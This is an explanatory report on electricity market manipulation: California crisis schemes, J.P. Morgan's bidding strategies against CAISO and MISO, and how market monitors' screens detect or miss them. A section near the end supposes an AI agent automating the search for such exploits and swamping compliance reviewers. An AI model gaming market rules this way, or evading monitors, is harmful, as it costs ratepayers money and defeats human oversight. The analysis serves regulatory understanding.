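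Joskow and Kahn (2001), in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, accepted several corrections to their data. After they also added real-time prices and reserve payments, the gap between actual and competitive prices grew from $57 to $90 for June and from $44 to $99 for August. They replied that Alamitos 2 was the only unprofitable case among about 660 in their June sample, and that owners who were really guessing at demand would have guessed too high more often. But on breakdowns, they conceded that "All of the outages may have been forced", and they could show only that outages were much more common than in the past.

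Their best evidence that firms withheld power is a comparison between companies. Duke Energy had sold about 90 percent of its potential output in advance at agreed prices, so it gained little from a higher market price. It produced proportionally more from its southern plants than the three other large owners there, and it reported fewer breakdowns. One would expect this if the others were withholding power, but Duke is only one company, and its plants may have been in better shape.

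Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* points out that a price above running costs doesn't prove market power, because prices also have to cover the cost of building plants. It argues that withholding is a better test. This is a fair reason not to treat the 59 percent as precise. But markups averaged less than 2 percent in the winters of 1998–99 and 1999–2000, so a cost that the measure always leaves out can't explain markups of 50 percent or more in the summer of 2000.

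CAISO had also long held that market power caused most of the overcharges, according to Knowledge Problem's *CA Electricity Prices Result Of Market Power, Not Gaming*. California was asking FERC for $8.9 billion in refunds, and a FERC judge had recommended $1.8 billion.

FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that attempts to manipulate the market would have failed if it had not already been malfunctioning. They blamed the malfunction on a shortage of supply, a flawed design and inconsistent rules. They also found that rapid trading by one company at Topock, a gas hub on California's border, had substantially raised gas prices throughout the state. Both economic studies took the price of gas as given, so they count any such increase as an ordinary cost of production.

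### The utilities' false forecasts

Like Enron and the power-plant owners, the big utilities tried to move prices, in their case by understating their demand in the day-ahead auction.

Suppose a utility needs 9,000 MW for an hour. If it buys everything a day ahead, the price is $200 per MWh and it pays $1.8 million. If it bids for only 6,000 MW, the day-ahead price falls to $150. It then buys the other 3,000 MW in real time at $220 and pays $1.56 million in total, saving $240,000 on the same amount of electricity.

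*Inefficiencies and Market Power in Financial Arbitrage* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2008) presents statistical and documentary evidence that PG&E was doing this. Its motive changed in the summer of 2000. Once wholesale prices rose above the frozen retail price, the utilities lost money on the power they resold and had no obvious way to recover it. Day-ahead prices fell to more than 15 percent below real-time prices on average, and by September the real-time price was higher in over 70 percent of hours.

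Two of the same economists had written in 2002 that buyers could not exercise this kind of power, since a utility can't make its customers use less and sellers could always move to whichever market paid more. According to the later study, sellers didn't move enough because the rules on speculative trading were vague and most firms avoided it for fear of penalties. The few that did trade profited from the price gap between the markets, so they had no reason to close it completely.

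Fat Boy was one way to trade on that gap. FERC later described the traders' overstated demand as a direct response to the utilities' understated demand, and said the overstatement had often helped keep the grid reliable. It also said the utilities' false forecasts had caused serious operating problems and broken the tariff's rules. FERC fined none of the utilities, because it reasoned that a strategy for paying less produces no profits to hand back. Kleit quotes FERC's order in a chapter of the 2018 book *Modern Energy Market Manipulation*. He considers the utilities the clearest manipulators of the crisis and notes that they later collected money from the traders in court.

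### Were the traders correcting prices?

Kleit's chapter extends this argument to other trades. Jonathan Falk, a vice president of the consulting firm NERA, had made a similar case earlier. Falk reasoned that society loses when the same product sells at two prices. He argued that most of the ten strategies in the Enron memos brought the prices of similar products closer together, and he saw no evidence that on balance they had hurt the market.

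The argument works well for Fat Boy. It also works for reserve buybacks by firms that had a plant on standby. Kleit points out that grid operators later allowed a comparable trade in energy.

Paper trading is harder to defend. Kleit compares it to short selling on a commodity exchange, where nobody has to own the grain they promise to deliver. The exchange can fine a seller who fails to deliver, but a fine paid after a power plant fails doesn't prevent a blackout. Kleit acknowledges that an electricity shortage may be more serious than a grain shortage, and reports an objection by Taylor and colleagues (2015) that informal promises of power at short notice did not meet the western grid's reliability rules.

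How much harm Ricochet did depends on when traders used it. Before November 2000, CAISO made few emergency purchases outside its formal market, so traders were probably after the ordinary gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. They raised the day-ahead price, which the utilities were holding down, but did little to lower the real-time price, because every megawatt they moved into real time left the utilities with another megawatt to buy there. In December, when CAISO was paying whatever sellers asked, the trade looks more like a way around the price cap. Kleit would still ask who deserved the money, because if the cap was too low, sellers were recovering income that a free market would have given them. That is a reasonable argument against price caps, but the December trades produced no extra electricity for the extra money.

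Even Kleit, who defends other exploits, regards Death Star as complicated theft and Load Shift as straightforward manipulation, though probably not very profitable.

### Did the exploits cause the blackouts?

Robert McCullough, an energy consultant, told a California Senate committee in 2002 that false schedules might have made lines into northern California look full when they were not, or made CAISO believe that someone had relieved real congestion. He also thought CAISO had failed to use the lines through the Northwest to get around the bottleneck at Path 15.

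CAISO replied with *Did Any of Enron's Trading and Scheduling Practices Contribute to Outages* (Hildebrandt, 2002). Its main point is that schedules set payments in advance, while CAISO's operators worked from measured demand and flows on the day. A fictitious schedule could therefore cost someone money without taking any power off the grid.

Hildebrandt tested this on 17 January 2001, a blackout day that McCullough had singled out. The line from Oregon had plenty of room, but no supplier in the Northwest had offered power over it in CAISO's formal real-time market, so CAISO bought what it could by direct arrangement. CAISO was also sending more than 1,000 MW from southern California to the Northwest on a separate line, so that the power could return to northern California through Oregon. That separate line was full, which rebuts the charge that CAISO had overlooked the route. Enron cancelled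 no schedules that day. It overstated its demand, but that meant it delivered more power than its customers needed.

Hildebrandt showed that Fat Boy reduced the expected shortfall in the emergency of 22 May 2000, contrary to McCullough, who also blamed Fat Boy for that emergency on the theory that it hid power from CAISO. CAISO forecast demand from actual use and ignored the invented demand, so the extra power from Enron and another firm reduced the expected shortfall by 1,000 to 2,000 MW.

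McCullough dismissed the report in the Los Angeles Times article *Cal-ISO Says Enron Didn't Force Blackouts*, calling it an attempt to avoid embarrassment and saying that CAISO had created some of the congestion itself through its transmission contracts. CAISO was indeed judging its own performance, and it had not seen all the Enron documents that McCullough had. But Hildebrandt's case is much stronger on how the schemes worked, because McCullough's argument requires Fat Boy to have removed power from the system, when it actually added power.

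CAISO blamed the blackouts on a lack of transmission to the north and on how little power suppliers offered. Suppliers may still have been at fault, since they could have offered little because they were withholding plants. By January 2001, high prices had also ruined the utilities' credit, and sellers' doubts about being paid made the power shortage worse. The exploits contributed to those prices, but probably only a little.

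### Three kinds of harm

Some of the California trades were paid for providing nothing, some made the grid harder to run, and some exposed an incorrect price. A single trade can do more than one of these.

| Trade | Paid for no useful service? | Made the grid harder to run? | Narrowed a price gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules on dead lines | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Death Star | Yes | Possibly, by hiding congestion | No |
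| Exports cancelled after payment | Yes | Yes, the line stayed overbooked | No |
| Ricochet in December 2000 | Largely | No sign of it | No |
| Fat Boy | No | No, it added supply in real time | Yes |
| Utilities' understated demand | No, but it cut what they paid sellers | Yes | No, it widened one |
| Buybacks with a plant on standby | No | No | Yes |
| Buybacks without a plant | Yes | Yes, if CAISO needed the reserves | Yes |

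Harm to the grid is the most urgent of the three because an operator can't undo a blackout. A pure transfer is less urgent because the operator can recover the money after settlement and correct the formula. Banning a trade that narrows a price gap leaves the gap in place, so the operator would do better to find out why the two prices differ. In California, the cause was often a price cap or a utility's false forecast.

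Profit doesn't show how much harm an exploit did, because a trader earned the same from selling reserves and buying them back whether or not a plant could have supplied them.

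## How did J.P. Morgan find twelve new exploits in a redesigned market?

CAISO opened a redesigned market on 1 April 2009. It had separate prices at individual points on the grid instead of prices for a few large zones, and its software accounted for how fast each plant could raise or lower its output. Traders could no longer buy back reserves they had sold a day ahead, so Get Shorty no longer worked. In September 2010, J.P. Morgan's energy-trading arm began making large profits from two gas-fired units that had lost money all year.

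FERC's 2013 order describes twelve bidding strategies that the company used between then and November 2012. Nine were in California and three were in the Midwest market run by MISO, a similar grid operator. J.P. Morgan accepted the facts in the order but neither admitted nor denied breaking any rules. FERC labelled the first eight strategies A to H, and not all of them made money.

### Old plants and a fixed rent

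J.P. Morgan bought Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, in the spring of 2008 and took over its contract to rent the output of several gas-fired plants in southern California. The contract with the plants' owner, AES, lasted until May 2018, and the rent was $170 million a year whether the plants ran or not. The plants could produce about 4,000 MW in total. Their units dated from the 1950s and 1960s and burned more gas per MWh than modern ones. Day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35 per MWh, which was usually less than the plants cost to run.

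Until the end of 2010 this was mostly Southern California Edison's problem, because J.P. Morgan was in turn renting the units to Edison. J.P. Morgan would get four of them back in January 2011 and six more a year later. Partly to practise, it took short-term rights to two other old units, Huntington Beach 3 and 4, starting in January 2010. It tried different ways of bidding them for eight months, but CAISO rarely selected them. In July John Bartholomew, who knew the California market from a job at Edison, joined the team in Houston that devised the bids. J.P. Morgan began Strategy A on 8 September.

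In October the team sent executives a spreadsheet with a "blue sky" estimate that the California plants could earn between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion by 2018, after rent and all other costs, if CAISO kept accepting similar bids. If the plants earned nothing, J.P. Morgan would still owe more than $1.5 billion. The owner of an efficient plant can make money by bidding its costs and letting the software select it. J.P. Morgan could not do that with these plants, so it had much more to gain from studying the rules.

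### Strategy A

Huntington Beach 3 could not run reliably below 91 MW, and its maximum was about 225 MW. The owner of a plant like this gives CAISO one price for running at minimum output, fixed for a month, and hourly prices for any energy above that. J.P. Morgan set the minimum-output price at $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per MWh, which was the tariff's limit of twice the estimated cost.

At that price alone, the software would have left the unit off. But J.P. Morgan bid -$30 per MWh for all output above the minimum, the lowest bid allowed and in effect an offer to pay CAISO to take the power. At full output the two bids averaged about $19 per MWh, well below the market price, so the software selected the unit. The negative bid cost J.P. Morgan nothing directly, because CAISO paid the market price for the energy regardless of the bid.

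In the real-time market, a plant can buy back energy it sold a day ahead. J.P. Morgan offered to do this at about 120 percent of the day-ahead price. Whenever the real-time price was lower, the software accepted the offer and sent the unit back down to 91 MW. J.P. Morgan then ran only the expensive minimum block, at a loss.

The profit came from the formula for bid cost recovery, which CAISO explained in *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011). CAISO did not want to guarantee the price of energy that a plant had sold but never produced. Before subtracting a plant's market revenue for the day from its bid costs to get the top-up, it therefore multiplied the day-ahead amounts by an adjustment factor:

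factor = (actual output − minimum output) ÷ (day-ahead schedule − minimum output)

The factor could not go below 0 or above 1. A plant that produced everything it had sold scored 1, and a plant at its minimum scored 0. CAISO applied the factor to the bids above the minimum and to all the day-ahead revenue, but not to the price of the minimum block. At 0, the calculation left out the -$30 bids, which would have reduced the top-up. It also left out all the day-ahead revenue, even the revenue from the minimum block, which the plant had produced. CAISO then owed nearly the full price of the minimum block, and J.P. Morgan kept the market revenue as well.

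CAISO gives the example of a 400 MW plant with a minimum output of 100 MW, over one hour in which the market price is $35 both a day ahead and in real time.

- The plant asks $10,000 for its minimum block, which costs $5,000 to run, and bids -$30 on the other 300 MW. The total bid is $1,000 for 400 MW, or $2.50 per MWh, and the software schedules all of it.
- CAISO pays 400 × $35 = $14,000 for the day-ahead sale.
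- The plant offers $40 to buy back 300 MW in real time and gets it for $35, paying $10,500. It has $3,500 left and has spent $5,000, so it is losing $1,500.
- The top-up formula starts from $10,000 and counts none of the $14,000. It deducts $1,500, because the plant bought back 300 MW for $5 less than it had offered. The top-up is $8,500.

The plant ends the hour with a profit of $7,000. If the formula had counted the $14,000, the top-up would have been zero. (CAISO's testimony puts the plant's total receipts at $22,500, but that leaves out the $10,500 it paid for the buyback.)

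The $1,500 deduction explains why J.P. Morgan bid only slightly above the expected real-time price. A bid of $1,000 would have sent the plant down to its minimum more reliably, but the formula deducted the whole gap between the bid and the price. In another CAISO example, a plant buys back 100 MW at a market price of $50. A $1,000 bid reduces its top-up by $95,000, while a $60 bid reduces it by only $1,000. If the real-time price rose above J.P. Morgan's bid, the plant produced the power it had sold and still collected a top-up, though a smaller one.

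These are the figures for one unit on one day:

| Huntington Beach 4, 22 September 2010 | |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead sales | $143,930 |
| Real-time buybacks | −$71,968 |
| Market revenue | $71,962 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Loss at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Bid cost recovery | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

Over the six months to 10 March 2011, the two Huntington Beach units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in top-ups, for a profit of $27 million before rent. From January, J.P. Morgan also used the strategy on the four units that Edison had returned. CAISO paid $132 million in bid cost recovery between August 2010 and February 2011, and linked 43 percent of it to this kind of bidding. Electricity customers in California and buyers of its exports paid for the top-ups.

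CAISO had created the flaw while trying to prevent a different exploit. In simulations before the market opened, staff noticed that a plant could increase its top-up by ignoring real-time instructions. They responded by applying an adjustment factor to revenues as well as costs, but wrongly assumed that day-ahead revenue should be treated the same way. The mistake was in the rules from the first day but cost little until late summer 2010. The tariff allowed both of J.P. Morgan's unusual bids, and CAISO didn't consider either a problem by itself.

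In late April 2011 J.P. Morgan tried a similar pattern in the Midwest (Strategy H). When MISO cut a plant's output below its day-ahead schedule, the top-up was the size of the cut times the difference between the real-time price and the plant's day-ahead bid, so a lower bid produced a larger top-up. With a cut of 300 MW, a price of $30 and a bid of -$15, the top-up would be 300 × $45 = $13,500. J.P. Morgan's compliance staff wrote that the strategy might not pay "without unnecessary uplift payments", meaning top-ups.

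### Making the operator buy expensive power

Most of the other strategies combined a very cheap offer with a very expensive one. The cheap offer got the plant selected. A physical limit or reliability need then forced the operator to buy something more from the same plant, at a price J.P. Morgan had set far above the market.

The simplest case involved ramp limits, which restrict how fast a plant can change its output. A plant that has to be at full power at noon must already be partway there at 11 a.m. In January 2011, J.P. Morgan self-scheduled two units at Alamitos for every third hour (Strategy B). Self-scheduling means accepting the market price, and the software gave it priority by treating it as a bid of -$825. For the two hours in between, J.P. Morgan asked $73 to $98 per MWh. The units could not drop to their minimum and climb back in time, so the software scheduled them in those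 hours too, and CAISO paid the asking price.

CAISO's market monitor worked out the same exploit in theory five months later. In *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011), filed that June, CAISO said it had "not yet observed" anyone using it. In the monitor's example, which assumed much more aggressive bids than J.P. Morgan's, a 300 MW plant could collect a top-up of about $193,000 by asking $1,000 per MWh in the hours on either side of one self-scheduled hour.

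J.P. Morgan tried a variant, Strategy G, in the Midwest on 16 February 2011. Its bids for the next day alternated between about $10 in odd-numbered hours and as much as $178 in even-numbered ones. MISO's software scheduled the plant during the expensive hours as expected, but blocked top-ups for periods when a plant was ramping. J.P. Morgan lost $139,000 that day.

Strategy C, from January to March 2011, relied on a reserve service called regulation down, in which a plant stands ready to reduce its output on CAISO's signal. A plant already at its minimum output can't go lower, so the software had to buy enough energy to keep the plant well above that level. J.P. Morgan self-scheduled the reserve service and asked $60 to $88 per MWh for the energy.

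### Across midnight

CAISO ran a separate day-ahead auction for each day, so its software scheduled a plant for Monday evening before it had the owner's bids for Tuesday morning. In Strategy D, which ran from April to June 2011, J.P. Morgan bid -$30 for the last hours of the day and then, in the auction for the next day, $999 for midnight to 2 a.m.

CAISO's filing gives the example of a 300 MW plant with a minimum output of 25 MW. The cheap evening bids put the plant at 300 MW in the last hour before midnight. For the first hour of the new day, the plant bids $1,000 per MWh for anything above its minimum, so the software would otherwise schedule only 25 MW. But the plant can come down only to 125 MW in that hour, so the software has to schedule the extra 100 MW, at a bid cost of $100,000. The software treats this cost as unavoidable and ignores it when deciding whether to select the plant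 for the rest of the day.

Because of the adjustment factor, J.P. Morgan had to time the plant's real-time output carefully. For most of the day the plant still had to run at its minimum, so that the -$30 bids would drop out of the formula. After midnight it had to run above its minimum, because CAISO would cover the $1,000 bid only for energy the plant actually produced. J.P. Morgan therefore needed to bring its plants back up in the last two hours of the evening, which it could do with a low real-time bid or a self-schedule. The example plant collects $114,477 in top-ups for the day. Without the midnight step it would get $24,417, and its total income would fall a few thousand dollars short of its costs.

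J.P. Morgan collected $999 per MWh this way in hours when the market price was about $12. From 1 April to 18 June 2011, the company spent about $29 million running its California plants and earned $17 million at market prices. It received another $26 million in top-ups and $6 million from manual orders by CAISO's operators, for a profit of roughly $20 million before rent.

J.P. Morgan had tried something similar in Michigan six months earlier (Strategy F). On Friday 29 October 2010 it bid its plant there for the next three days with a minimum run time of four hours, the shortest period for which the operator could switch the plant on. On Saturday afternoon the traders learned that MISO had selected the plant for the last four hours of Sunday. They then changed Monday's bids, raising the minimum run time from four hours to 20 and the price for the first 14 hours from $80 per MWh to $1,000.

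MISO's software would have had to keep the plant on for another 16 hours on Monday. The top-up would have been about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas. A MISO operator intervened by hand, so J.P. Morgan didn't get the money. This bid also misstated a physical fact about the plant. On the Friday, J.P. Morgan's compliance staff had written that a 20-hour minimum was "inconsistent with the design of the equipment".

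In 2012 J.P. Morgan exploited minimum run times in California, using units that had to run for at least 24 hours. It bid -$30 for the three hours before midnight and high prices for the following day. After selecting a unit for those three hours, the software often kept it on for another 21, and CAISO paid twice the estimated cost for the minimum block throughout. In another version, J.P. Morgan self-scheduled a unit from 11 p.m. to midnight and bid high for the rest of the day. The software often scheduled the unit for the preceding 23 hours as well.

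### Reserves the plant could not deliver

CAISO's operators can order a plant to run outside the auction when the grid needs it, called an exceptional dispatch. CAISO usually had to pay the plant its bid if that was above the market price. In April 2011 J.P. Morgan found a way to make these orders necessary (Strategy E).

A plant that sells ten-minute reserves must be able to increase its output by the amount sold within ten minutes. CAISO's example plant can add only about 17 MW in that time when running at its 25 MW minimum, but 60 MW when running at 125 MW. The software used the higher figure in both cases, so CAISO could buy 60 MW of reserves from the plant when it could deliver only about 17 MW.

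Between 14 and 22 April, J.P. Morgan offered reserves for $1 and then asked $999 per MWh for energy in real time. The software took the cheap reserves but left the plants at their minimum output because their energy was expensive. When CAISO's operators needed the reserves to be usable, they had to order the plants to produce more and pay the $999 price. Raising the example plant's output by 100 MW would cost about $100,000 an hour.

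Over five days that April, CAISO paid almost $5.3 million for exceptional dispatches at close to $1,000 per MWh. Of that, $3.6 million went to making reserve awards deliverable. The software had been awarding undeliverable reserves since 2009, and operators had coped. The problem became expensive when several plants ran at minimum output during the morning and evening hours in which CAISO most needed reserves.

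Two of the 2012 strategies also targeted exceptional dispatches. In one, J.P. Morgan waited until CAISO announced that it would need a unit, then raised the unit's real-time bid from under $50 to $1,000 before the deadline for changing bids. In the other, it bid so high in both markets that the software would normally pass the unit over, leaving it available for a manual order at $1,000. These strategies mostly failed because a rule by then allowed CAISO to ignore many such bids and pay the market rate. In *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), CAISO said the rule had prevented $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from J.P. Morgan's units.

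### Trial, feedback and scaling

The strategies look more closely related when they are in order of their starting dates.

| Started | Market | What the strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | California | Top-up formula (A) |
| October 2010 | Midwest | Midnight boundary and minimum run time (F) |
| January 2011 | California | Ramp limits (B) |
| January 2011 | California | Energy needed to support a reserve service (C) |
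| February 2011 | Midwest | Ramp limits (G) |
| April 2011 | California | Midnight boundary and ramp limits (D) |
| April 2011 | California | Undeliverable reserves (E) |
| April 2011 | Midwest | Top-up formula (H) |
| March to November 2012 | California | Minimum run time (two strategies), exceptional dispatch (two strategies) |

J.P. Morgan seems to have reused ideas from each market in the other. It used ramp limits in California in January and in the Midwest in February. It used the midnight boundary in Michigan in October and in California in April. The two markets had different tariffs, but both scheduled one day at a time and accounted for the physical limits of plants.

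J.P. Morgan could test an idea quickly, even though it could not see other companies' bids. A trader submitted bids in the morning, and by the afternoon the operator had reported which plants it had selected, for how much energy and at what price. Official settlement statements came later, so J.P. Morgan's real-time desk kept its own daily estimates of profit and loss. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the company tested its strategies this way until it could usually predict what the software would do.

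Tests were also cheap compared with what a working exploit earned, so J.P. Morgan could afford many failures. The $139,000 it lost on a failed test in the Midwest was only slightly more than the profit one unit, Huntington Beach 4, made on 22 September.

When a strategy worked, J.P. Morgan used it on more plants, as it did with Strategy A in January 2011. When CAISO changed a rule, the company looked for a variant. CAISO made its first repair in March 2011, and the bidding stopped for about ten days. On 1 April some of the same plants were again bidding -$30 in the day-ahead market and buying the energy back in real time. This earned little at first. The midnight payments began in the middle of the month, reached their highest level so far on 31 May, and stayed high in most of the weeks that followed. In June CAISO reported that the bidding had been "further refined" over the previous two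 weeks. After another repair, J.P. Morgan bid its plants at cost from July 2011 to February 2012 while it "assessed alternative bid strategies", according to the settlement, and then moved on to the four 2012 strategies.

According to FERC, J.P. Morgan began ten of the twelve strategies while enforcement staff were investigating, but the dates don't prove that the company knew this each time. FERC ordered its formal investigation in August 2011, after the first eight strategies had begun, so FERC must be counting an earlier, informal stage. The first questions to the company that FERC describes came from CAISO's monitor in March 2011. J.P. Morgan may not have known of any investigation when it started strategies B, C and G, but it started the other seven of the ten after those questions.

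It is less clear how the traders first found Strategy A. They knew the top-up formula, which CAISO had published in its settlement manual, and understood what a factor of zero did to it. Based on FERC's account, they could have spotted the flaw by reading the formula, or noticed an oddly large payment during their eight months of experiments and worked backwards.

### What an AI agent could automate

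Much of this work was choosing numbers, submitting them, reading a report and choosing again. An AI agent with access to a plant's bids could do all of that. A machine has an advantage because there are so many possibilities. Even with two prices, -$30 and $1,000, there are about 16.8 million ways to price the 24 hours of a day.

Some of J.P. Morgan's exploits would be easier to find by trial and error than others. The 120 percent rule is probably one of the easier ones. The top-up rises steadily as the real-time bid falls towards the expected price, so small adjustments would bring an agent close to the traders' strategy. The midnight exploit is harder to find because its parts earn little separately. In CAISO's example, a plant that already bids -$30 in the evening and $1,000 after midnight loses money until it also runs at full output just before midnight. An agent would have to keep losing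 money long enough to try that last change, or understand the rules well enough to predict the profit.

Reading the rules might therefore matter more than speed. Testing in the live market yields only one full day's result per plant per day, or about 180 in six months. An agent that could turn the published tariff and settlement formulas into a program could test millions of bids against past prices without burning any gas. It could also test bids under each new rule on the day the operator proposed it, whereas J.P. Morgan took weeks or months to come up with a variant.

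A simulation built from published rules would miss anything outside them, such as a person at MISO stepping in to stop a $2.5 million payment. People would also still have to rent the plants and answer to the market monitor. J.P. Morgan's compliance staff twice objected in writing to the Midwest bids. But they were checking a few traders with one plant, and an agent that tried a new variant every day on every plant would give them far more to read.

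## How do market monitors find an exploit?

Unlike J.P. Morgan's compliance staff, CAISO's market monitor had to watch every market participant, and most of them had no reason to explain their behavior. The monitor relied on screens, which are computer searches for trades or payments that fit a suspicious pattern.

### What the monitor can and cannot see

The monitor has a nearly complete record of activity inside CAISO's system, including every bid and schedule, each plant's metered output, the price in each hour and every payment. This is enough to calculate the profit on a trade like Get Shorty.

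A grid operator's own records don't show what happens to power after it leaves the grid. To look for Ricochet, in which power left California and came back at a higher price, California's grid operator, CAISO, measured the overlap between each firm's exports and the imports the same firm sold in real time. If a second firm brought the power back, the only trace was a tag, a record that traders file when they schedule power across several grids. CAISO had the tags for 2000 and 2001 only on paper, so somebody had to read them one at a time.

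Private contracts are even harder for a monitor to detect. Enron took half of some partners' profits on energy, but the partners' schedules looked like those of any small utility. FERC's staff learned the contract terms by demanding documents from the companies. The monitor also can't see a trader's reason for submitting a bid, and that reason often matters most once a case reaches FERC.

### The search for circular schedules

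Death Star's paper loops appeared in CAISO's records as an import and an export of equal size. CAISO's monitor searched for them like this:

1. For each firm and each hour, match every import with every export of about the same number of megawatts. Do this separately for the day-ahead and hour-ahead schedules.
2. List the lines that each pair would use inside CAISO's system. Add the congestion fee for every line where the pair runs against the crowded direction, subtract it where the pair runs with the crowd, and multiply the result by the megawatts.
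3. Keep the pairs for which the result is positive.
4. Add up the money for each firm.

The program matched 270,000 pairs. In about 6 percent of them, one import matched several exports, so the monitor counted some money twice. It left the duplicates in because it was short of staff and any combination might be worth investigating.

The monitor had deliberately "cast a broad net," which was a sensible way to choose which contracts to request. But the net also caught honest sales, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone stole.

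The first version of the search, from October 2002, found $14.4 million. The corrected version found $21.5 million. The monitor had made three mistakes:

- It had ignored older transmission contracts, whose holders neither paid nor received congestion fees.
- It had treated trades on a direct-current line between southern California and the Northwest as if they also used Path 15 and Path 26.
- It had miscalculated congestion in the hour-ahead market.

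The corrections changed some firms' figures a great deal.

| Congestion payments for matched pairs | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Coral Power | $3.88 million | $6.39 million |
| Enron | $2.80 million | $5.31 million |
| Mirant | $0.50 million | $1.92 million |
| Idaho Power | $0.67 million | $0.09 million |
| City of Anaheim | $0.15 million | 0 |
| All firms | $14.43 million | $21.48 million |

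The first version listed Anaheim as having collected $150,557 from trades that resembled Death Star. The corrections reduced that figure to zero, mainly because of the older contracts. CAISO had already given the first version to law enforcement agencies, and it had published it on 7 January 2003, ten days before it issued the corrections.

The search was also easy to evade. A trader could schedule two imports of 50 MW and one export of 100 MW, and the program would find no equal pair. Two firms could also split the loop between them, as could one firm using two identities.

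Widening the search from single firms to all firms adds many more pairs to check, and many more honest trades would match by chance. If 20 firms each have ten imports and ten exports in an hour, matching within each firm means checking 2,000 pairs, while matching across all of them means checking 40,000. The monitor tried to sort real loops from honest sales by reading a sample of tags. In many cases, perhaps most, the firm had filed no tag or the tag did not show where the power began and ended.

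FERC used the results as evidence anyway. In June 2003 it ordered CAISO to give the accused firms the underlying transactions and a description of the screens within 21 days, according to Hildebrandt's testimony. A firm in Anaheim's position needs that information to find the mistake, but other traders can use the description to learn which patterns to avoid.

### Dead lines and the question of intent

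Some firms collected congestion payments for scheduling power on lines that were out of service. To find these payments, the monitor first had to work out which lines had been out, because CAISO had not kept a history of the capacity its software assumed for each line. It looked for lines where the final schedules in the two directions cancelled out almost exactly and where there was a congestion fee. It then calculated what each firm had received:

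payment = D × d + (H − D) × h

D and H are the megawatts the firm had scheduled after the day-ahead and hour-ahead markets, and d and h are the congestion fees in those markets. If a firm scheduled 100 MW in the day-ahead market at a fee of $20 per MW, then raised its schedule to 150 MW in the hour-ahead market at a fee of $30 per MW, it received $2,000 for the first 100 MW and $1,500 for the additional 50 MW.

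The monitor used CAISO's outage log to judge whether the trader knew the line was out, which this calculation doesn't show. It classed a day-ahead schedule as "avoidable" if CAISO had approved the outage by 10 a.m. two days before delivery, a day before the market closed. An hour-ahead schedule was avoidable if CAISO had approved the outage at least six hours before delivery and before the day of delivery began. The monitor classed a payment as "unavoidable" if the outage began after the hour-ahead market had run, and everything else as "indeterminate".

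| Payments on dead lines | 2000 | 2001 | January to June 2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | $43,191 | $221,757 | $212,775 | $477,724 |
| Indeterminate | $3,442,997 | $244,144 | $521,167 | $4,208,308 |
| Unavoidable | 0 | $12,496 | 0 | $12,496 |

The avoidable share is about 10 percent, but this figure depends heavily on the Four Corners outage, which accounts for nearly all of the payments in 2000. Excluding that year, the avoidable share is 36 percent.

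An "avoidable" payment does not prove that the trader acted deliberately. The trader could have had time to learn of the outage but not looked, or could have left a standing offer in place, as Powerex said it did. An "indeterminate" payment could also have gone to a trader who acted deliberately. The log recorded when CAISO approved an outage, but to prove that a trader knew about it, an investigator would need to know when the trader read the notice.

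### The payments that pointed to J.P. Morgan

J.P. Morgan's bids were easier to trace because the profit came from CAISO itself. When a plant bids its true costs, a make-whole payment can only bring it back to break-even, so the payment should be about the same size as the plant's loss at market prices.

Under Strategy A, the two Huntington Beach units collected top-ups worth about four and a half times what they lost at market prices. The tariff let owners bid above cost for minimum output, so an honest owner could also make some profit from top-ups, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

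The company's own managers could see the same pattern. A presentation to executives in January 2011 showed that since September the units had earned $14 million in the market, against costs of $17.7 million, and collected $24 million in top-ups. According to FERC, the presentation described a "new asset optimization strategy".

The other warning sign was that J.P. Morgan kept bidding -$30 per MWh while losing money in the market day after day. An owner in that position would normally ask for a higher price or leave the plant off. A monitor can spot this pattern without knowing which part of the formula the trader is exploiting.

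A plant can also receive high top-ups without gaming the market. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) describes how the agency's staff compare each plant's top-ups with those of similar plants. One gas plant had received more than any other generator over a month. It received most of this money when it used an extra burner, which it offered at nearly twice its reference level, the market's estimate of a plant's costs. Staff phoned the owner and concluded that the offers were close to the real costs. The owner had not updated the reference level.

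### Questioning the bank

CAISO's monitor also began with phone calls, asking J.P. Morgan in March and April 2011 why it was bidding this way. The traders answered that they wanted CAISO to select the plants and that they wanted to respond to the real-time market. They did not mention top-ups or the adjustment factor in the top-up formula, although they understood how both affected their profits.

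The monitor then asked why J.P. Morgan bid -$30 instead of self-scheduling, which would also have got the plants selected. The company replied that self-scheduling would make its pay unpredictable and possibly too low. It left out the most important difference, that a self-scheduled plant could not collect top-ups. FERC also pointed out that the company had been self-scheduling other units between January and March.

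The monitor also wanted to know how the traders measured their profits before the official settlement statements arrived. It asked for the spreadsheets in late March and again in May. On 13 June J.P. Morgan sent accounting reports, which the team that designed the bids did not use. The real-time desk's daily estimates, which a member of that team consulted, did not arrive until 18 October.

Much of the delay came from a legal argument, which FERC's *Order Suspending Market-Based Rate Authority* (2012) traces through the correspondence. Under CAISO's tariff, once the monitor has enough credible information about a suspected violation, it must refer the violation to FERC and stop investigating it unless FERC says to continue. The rule keeps two bodies from running separate investigations, but it also gave J.P. Morgan a reason to withhold documents.

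CAISO told J.P. Morgan in March that it intended to refer the matter to FERC. On 18 May, the day the documents were due, J.P. Morgan's lawyers wrote that the monitor should make the referral and stop requesting information. The monitor made the referral two days later. On 24 June, FERC's enforcement staff told the lawyers by e-mail that it had "expressly directed" the monitor to keep seeking full answers. The lawyers replied "Thank you", but J.P. Morgan continued to describe its answers as voluntary.

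In February 2012, CAISO fined J.P. Morgan $486,000 after deciding that its full response had arrived 162 days late. The fine came to $3,000 a day, far less than the plants had been earning, so it gave the company little reason to respond faster.

J.P. Morgan did itself more damage by fighting the fine. In May 2012 it complained to FERC that nobody had told it the monitor had permission to continue. After FERC's enforcement staff produced e-mails showing otherwise, the company withdrew the complaint and admitted a "factual error", saying its outside lawyers had not remembered the messages. FERC did not believe this, because the lawyers had discussed the same tariff clause with FERC staff three days before filing.

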